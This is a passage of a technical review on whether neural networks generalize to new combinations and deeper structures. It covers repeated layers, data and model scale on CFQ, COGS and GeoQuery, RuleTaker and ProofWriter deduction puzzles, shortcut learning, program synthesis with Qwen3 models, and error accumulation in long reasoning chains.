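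An ordinary repeated layer stopped being reliable somewhere between 18 and 31 updates, and widening it didn't help. Kavuncu and Hafez then multiplied the vectors carried over from the previous repeat by 0.9 and changed nothing else. All five training runs now worked at 60 updates, getting an average of 99.6% of rows completely right. Of 30 runs across six designs in which the carried state fades in some way, 29 still got more than half of the rows right after 1,000 updates.

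The ordinary layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a small error in that vector can persist indefinitely. Multiplying the received vector by 0.9 at each repeat shrinks an uncorrected error by nearly half in six repeats (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This change adds no parameters or steps, so the earlier limit came from how the network passed its state from one repeat to the next.

This is the strongest result on productivity here, but Rule 30 is a favorable task. Every update applies the same rule, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. The network doesn't have to work out which operation comes next, the step that became unreliable in the networks Liang and colleagues examined. A task with many different operations, or with branches like gCOG's, may not benefit as much.

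### Choosing the number of repeats

A network that repeats a layer also needs a way to decide when to stop. Kavuncu and Hafez ran the layer once per update, and Jung and colleagues ran it once per swap, so the question determined the number of repeats. With a two-layer block, using 25% more repeats than swaps raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but using three times as many repeats as swaps gave only 24.4%. No number of repeats helped with 40 to 80 swaps.

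Kohli and colleagues didn't give their networks the number of lookups. They trained one version with a random number of repeats, between two and eight, for each batch. With the matched training data, both this version and the one that always used eight repeats reached 19 lookups, but the random version's confidence declined more slowly when it ran for too long.

At test time, the network stops by itself. Stopping when another repeat hardly changed the predicted probabilities often ended the computation too early, while the network was still spreading its probability over many answers. Also requiring the network to be fairly confident gave better results, and the number of repeats then rose with the number of lookups.

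The loop can also run outside the network. Zhiyuan He built a system in which one network finds the parts of an expression that are ready to evaluate and a second replaces them with their values. The system feeds the shorter expression back in until a single value is left, so the expression determines the number of repeats. On Boolean expressions of depth 12, it got 66.7% right, compared with 51.8% for a network that answered directly. But when a version looped without dividing the work between two networks, its accuracy fell to about zero by depth 8 because errors accumulated over the rounds.

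## Does the pattern hold for larger pretrained models and for more data?

Nearly all the networks discussed so far were small and trained from scratch. The largest gCOG encoder had four layers, and its failure on deeper trees might not carry over to a network with thousands of times as many parameters or to one trained on far more examples.

Researchers usually test very large models by taking a network pretrained on large amounts of general text and adapting it to the task. That text may already have contained the "new" combinations or the deeper structures, which is why Ito and colleagues avoided pretrained networks.

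### More examples for a network of fixed size

*-CFQ (read "star-CFQ"; Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues, 2021) tested whether enough training data would make new combinations easy for Transformers. The models translated questions about films and the people who made them into database queries. The test questions used the same grammar rules as the training questions, about equally often, but combined them differently. Compound divergence measures this difference, and is zero when researchers split the questions at random. In earlier work with about 100,000 training examples, accuracy was above 98% at a divergence of zero and below 20% at 0.7.

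Tsarkov and colleagues varied the training set from about 10,000 to almost 900,000 examples while keeping the model size and number of training steps fixed. Even with the most data, a divergence of only 0.2 produced about ten times as many errors as a random split. Errors on random splits stopped falling at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples, but errors on new combinations at the higher divergences were still falling at the largest training sets.

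The fixed number of training steps probably limited performance on the largest datasets. With 90 times as many examples and the same number of steps, a network trains on each example a ninetieth as often. Larger datasets of this kind also contain more distinct combinations, so the study, unlike the later work on images, doesn't separate the amount of data from its variety.

They also enlarged the grammar and tested on random splits. Adding 15 sentence-building rules and two vocabulary rules raised the error rate more than adding four sentence-building rules and 187 vocabulary rules. New sentence structures were harder to learn than new words, even when the test questions resembled the training questions. None of these experiments tested deeper structures than those in training, so they provide evidence about systematicity but not productivity.

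### Larger models, used in three ways

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, varied the size of the model instead. They used T5, a family of encoder-decoder models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and PaLM, a family of decoder-only models with 8 billion to 540 billion. The models translated sentences into database queries or other formal expressions, and the researchers applied them in three ways:

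- Fine-tuning continues the training on the new task and adjusts all the weights.
- Prompt tuning leaves the weights alone and trains only 100 vectors that go in front of each input.
- In-context learning trains nothing. The researchers put solved examples from the training set in front of each question.

The table gives some of their scores on three datasets: CFQ (the film questions), GeoQuery (questions about US geography) and SMCalFlow (requests to a calendar assistant). The scores for new combinations are averages of three tests, and the scores in the other two columns are for examples longer than those in training.

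| Method and model | CFQ, new combinations | GeoQuery, new combinations | GeoQuery, longer | SMCalFlow, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, T5 60 million | 27.8% | 68.3% | 40.3% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning, T5 11 billion | 36.7% | 67.6% | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuning, PaLM 62 billion | 53.4% | 72.7% | 44.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt tuning, T5 60 million | 0.0% | 55.0% | 32.1% | 1.7% |
| Prompt tuning, T5 11 billion | 38.1% | 81.2% | 41.5% | 59.4% |
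| In-context, PaLM 8 billion | 1.0% | 42.5% | 28.8% | 3.3% |
| In-context, PaLM 540 billion | 8.4% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 13.9% |

With fine-tuning, a T5 model 180 times as large did no better on GeoQuery, either on new combinations or on longer examples, and only CFQ showed a clear gain from size. On gCOG, by contrast, size helped with new combinations. The evidence that size did not help with fine-tuning is tentative, because Qiu and colleagues ran each test once and chose the training settings on smaller models, which may have put the largest ones at a disadvantage.

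Larger fine-tuned models also made some errors that smaller ones avoided. One request was for a meeting "with my team". The smallest T5 model correctly looked up the user's team and invited its members, while the 11-billion-parameter model created an event titled "Team Meeting". The training set had about 21,000 examples, of which only 8 to 32 combined calendar requests with questions about who works with whom. The largest T5 model seems to have fitted the common pattern so closely that it failed to apply the rare one. On one GeoQuery test, 72% of that model's errors replaced the right sequence of three symbols with one more frequent in the training data.

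Prompt tuning and in-context learning improved much more with size than fine-tuning did, though they started from a lower level. The 11-billion-parameter T5 got 81.2% of GeoQuery's new combinations right with prompt tuning and 67.6% with fine-tuning. But on the calendar requests that combined two kinds of skill, with 32 such examples in training, it got 23.6% right with prompt tuning and 59.2% with fine-tuning.

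The in-context results on longer GeoQuery questions are the strongest sign in this study that size can improve productivity. Accuracy doubled from 28.8% to 57.9% between the smallest and largest PaLM, and the largest beat every fine-tuned model. But the largest PaLM had trained on a huge amount of other text, which probably contained many nested expressions longer than those in GeoQuery. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. On the longer calendar requests, the largest PaLM scored 13.9% when the examples resembled the question and 46.9% when they resembled the right answer. A user wouldn't have the right answer, but the difference indicates how much accuracy depends on the examples containing the right parts.

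### Deeper sentences in COGS

In COGS, the sentence-to-formula task, two of the 21 test categories contain deeper nesting than the training data. Qiu and colleagues used 50 items from each category, so a model that failed every item in those two and got everything else right would score 19/21, or 90.5%. Two of the five fine-tuned T5 models scored 90.5%, and the other three scored between 88.7% and 89.8%. Qiu and colleagues report that fine-tuned models had the most trouble with deeper nesting, though these scores don't prove that the models failed those particular items.

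The fine-tuned PaLM with 62 billion parameters reached 93.6%, or about 983 of the 1,050 items. Only 950 items are outside the two categories, so it must have got at least 33 of the 100 deeper items right. PaLM therefore showed some productivity at that size, although it also differs from T5 in design and pretraining.

Petty and colleagues found that extra layers helped with familiar structures on COGS but not with new ones. Early stopping, a known cause of low COGS scores, doesn't explain the failure on new structures, because they fine-tuned for a fixed 10,000 steps without it. They also compared models at points in pretraining when all of them predicted ordinary text equally well. The models with more layers still did better on the compositional tasks, so the extra layers did more than make the models better at language in general.

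The best number of layers for predicting text rose with model size, from 5 at 41 million parameters to 12 at 134 million and 24 at 374 million, but the later layers added little to performance on COGS.

### A large encoder that solved deeper problems

The clearest exception to the pattern comes from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which predates all of these studies. An encoder Transformer received a short list of facts and rules in English and had to classify a statement as true or false. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, then the statement "Bob is green" is true. This statement has depth 2 because reaching it takes two rules. Unlike in gCOG, each step needs the result of the one before.

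The encoder was RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, was pretrained on a large amount of English text, and answered each question in one pass. Clark and colleagues trained separate copies, each on questions up to a different depth, and tested them all on questions up to depth 5.

| Deepest training questions | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
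| 1 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

After training on questions up to depth 3, the network was almost perfect at depth 5. A copy with the same size and pretraining, trained only on questions up to depth 2, got 37.2% at depth 5, so the difference in this task came from the depth of the training questions.

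The copies trained on depths 0 and 1 are the closest match to the gCOG networks. Like those networks, they had not trained on nested steps and failed on the next level. Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker models therefore give some reason to think that training on a wider range of depths would have helped the gCOG encoders. They don't show that this would have been enough, because RoBERTa-large was also pretrained and far larger.

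Pretraining clearly helped. When Clark and colleagues replaced every word in the dataset with a random one, making knowledge of English useless, accuracy on questions up to depth 3 fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. The effect of size is harder to assess. BERT, an earlier pretrained encoder, did better than RoBERTa-large when both were trained on questions up to depth 2 (90.6% against 83.9% on the whole test set), but worse when both were trained on questions up to depth 3.

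The copy trained only on depth 0 scored about 11% at depth 5, far below the 50% expected by chance, because it had learned to treat any fact not on the list as false. About 89% of the questions at that depth must therefore concern facts that do follow from the rules. A network that treated every unlisted fact as true would score about 89% there, so 97.6% is less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. But that shortcut would fail on the easier questions, where many facts don't follow from the rules, and the copy trained up to depth 3 did well at every depth.

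Clark and colleagues also took true statements and deleted a sentence that the proof needed, so that the statement no longer followed. The network changed its answer to false 81% of the time, but in the remaining cases it still answered true.

### The same kind of puzzle, sampled differently

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, explain how a network can score well on such puzzles without learning to reason. They used BERT and a simplified version of the task, with questions of depth 0 to 6.

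They first showed that the network was big enough by choosing weights by hand. The first layer reads the input, and each later layer applies all the rules once, adding any new facts that follow. A network with n layers can then solve any problem that takes up to n − 2 steps. With these weights, their 12-layer BERT answered every question up to depth 10 correctly. By the same count, the 24 layers of RoBERTa-large are enough for 22 steps, so a shortage of layers can't explain why it failed at depth 5 after training up to depth 2.

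Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT in the ordinary way on puzzles generated by one of two methods. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements are true. The label-first method decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities. When the training and test puzzles came from the same method, BERT got at least 95.5% right at every depth. When it was trained on rule-first puzzles and tested on label-first ones, its accuracy at depth 6 was 57.3%. When it was trained on label-first puzzles and tested on rule-first ones, its accuracy was already down to 53.0% at depth 2.

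The test puzzles differed from the training ones in how useful certain statistical clues were, although they were no deeper and every kind of puzzle could occur in training. For example, a puzzle with more rules is more likely to make a given statement true, because extra rules can only add conclusions. In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" well over half the time for puzzles with more than 40 rules. Even when the training data included both rule-first and label-first puzzles, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% on puzzles generated by a slightly altered version of the label-first method.

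Clues like these could have helped RuleTaker on deeper questions if they worked the same way at depth 5 as at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, since their training data always included the test depths. But their results are a good reason to test an encoder on differently sampled puzzles before concluding that it has learned to chain rules to any depth.

Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, found a related weakness in RoBERTa-large, which did poorly when the test listed the rules in shuffled order. This suggests that it had relied on their usual order, but the test also had more people, objects and relations than the training data, so order may not be the only cause. The existing training data also had few deep questions, with 290,435 at depth 0 and 7,325 at depth 5. Adding 360,000 new examples, spread evenly over depths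 2 to 5, greatly improved accuracy on the deeper questions, as the coverage explanation predicts.

### Writing out the steps

Writing out intermediate results lets a model take more steps than a single pass allows, as Yuan and colleagues describe. A 24-layer network that writes 100 tokens goes through up to 2,400 layers in sequence, because it runs all 24 layers again for each token. Each step also becomes a shallow task, so a problem of depth 5 becomes five problems of depth 1.

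*ProofWriter* (2020) measures the effect on RuleTaker's puzzles. It compares two versions of the T5 model with 11 billion parameters. One writes the answer and then the whole proof. The other applies a single rule, adds the conclusion to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Both versions trained only on problems of depth 3 or less.

| Depth | Answers right, all at once | Answers right, one step at a time | Proofs right, all at once | Proofs right, one step at a time |
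|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

The version that writes everything at once puts the answer before the proof, so in effect it answers directly, without help from the proof. It got 72.9% of answers right at depth 5, fewer than the much smaller RoBERTa-large, although the two studies used slightly different versions of the data. The step-by-step version stayed close to 99%.

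Its proofs still contain some errors, which slowly accumulate. The share of correct proofs fell from 95.4% at depth 1 to 87.8% at depth 5, a much smaller drop than for the version that wrote whole proofs.

Proofs in the training data can help even without this repeated process. *PRover* (2020) reports improving on RuleTaker by 15% on the full test when both models trained only on depth-0 questions, by 10% when they trained on questions up to depth 1, and by 6% when they trained on questions up to depth 2. The gain came from training on proofs as well as answers.

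Step-by-step models still need good coverage, as the experiments with string functions and lookup tables showed.

### Larger models on short programs

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, November 2026) repeated the comparison of sizes with newer language models, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each task shows three pairs of colored grids, and the model has to write a short program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs are in a small language with 119 functions, which the models couldn't use before fine-tuning. Depth is the number of functions nested inside each other, so a program that rotates a grid and then recolors the result has depth 2.

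The researchers removed composition equivalence by rejecting any program if a shallower one did the same thing, and by choosing the three visible pairs so that shallow programs wouldn't fit them by accident. With 100 training programs of depth 2 that met both conditions, the 8-billion-parameter model solved about 18% of new depth-2 tasks. It solved fewer than 1% when shallower programs could do the same thing as the training programs.

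Their measure, called pass@64, counts a task as solved if at least one of 64 attempts is right. It is generous. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

The score therefore measures whether the model can find a right answer in 64 attempts, not how reliably it does so. In one run, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.4%, but only 2.0% of its individual attempts were right. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success on every task, the model would have solved about 73% of the tasks, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of them.

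The models trained on 450 programs of depth 1 and 100 of depth 2.

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 17.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 8 billion | 20.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 32 billion | 25.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

This looks like the split in gCOG, where larger models did better on new combinations of a familiar depth but barely better on deeper ones. The gains at depth 2 are modest. When the researchers repeated the 8-billion-parameter run with other random seeds, most scores were between 14% and 21%, so that model's lead over the smallest one may be due to chance. Each depth has 500 test tasks, so 1.0% is five tasks and 2.4% is twelve.

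At depth 2, adding examples helped more than adding parameters. Increasing the number of depth-2 programs from 100 to 250 raised the smallest model's score from 17.0% to 29.6%, while the model with eight times as many parameters reached 25.4% on the original 100. Even with 250 programs, the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 2.0% of tasks at depth 3.

Training on deeper programs helped a little. With 500 programs of depth 3 added to the original mix, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 10.6% of depth-3 tasks, but only 2.4% at depth 4. Over three seeds, adding 250 such programs raised the average at depth 4 from 0.9% to 2.3%, and adding 500 brought no further gain. These gains are far smaller than RuleTaker's jump to near-perfect scores, but the tasks are also much harder. The model has to find a program without being given a description of it, and the number of possible programs grows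 quickly with depth. Some of the failure at depth 3 is probably a failure to find the right program rather than an inability to carry out three known steps.

Rewarding the model for correct programs barely helped. Ma and Anand trained the 8-billion-parameter model this way for 150 more steps on depth-3 tasks alone, and its score rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. At most one attempt in 2,048 succeeded, so there were almost no successes to reinforce.

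The researchers switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so all these models answered without written reasoning. They then tried adding a written explanation before each training program. With 100 depth-2 programs, this lowered the score at depth 2 from 20.4% to about 12.5%. The models' explanations often described the grids incorrectly, or named one function while the program used another. Writing out steps helps when a model can do each step reliably, and a few hundred examples weren't enough to teach that. The training explanations came from a fixed template, so this result doesn't show how well the models would do with their own reasoning switched on.

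### The errors that remain in long chains

With written reasoning, as with repeated layers, a single wrong step can spoil everything that follows. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this on puzzles that ask for a series of moves to turn one arrangement of items into another. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of moves that solves it. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues estimate that accuracy drops below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31 moves.

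They argue that the chance of an error rises as the chain gets longer, because the model finds it harder to pick out the current state among everything it has written. Their formula for the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ says how fast attention degrades, and L is the number of steps over which attention remains usable. The values they use for GPT-4o correspond to an error rate of about 2% at the start, rising by 0.1 percentage points with each step. This gives a 78% chance of a perfect 10-step chain and about 34% for 30 steps (a constant 2% would give 55%), in line with the measured scores. Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to the overall scores and didn't measure errors step by step. The puzzles also require a search for the right moves, so some failures may have nothing to do with losing track of the state.

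In experiments on open models, the depth at which accuracy crosses 50% grew with the square root of the model's width, so doubling that depth would take a network four times as wide. If this holds more generally, widening a model increases this depth only slowly.

These depths are not limits on the strongest models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than GPT-4o. The single-pass results on T5, RoBERTa-large and Qwen3 are not limits on them either, because today's leading models usually reason in writing before they answer and can often run code. Running code changes the problem more than adding parameters does, because the model only has to describe the steps and a program carries them out exactly. On one of the puzzle sets, the models that Guo and colleagues tested got 17% to 42% right with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could use tools.
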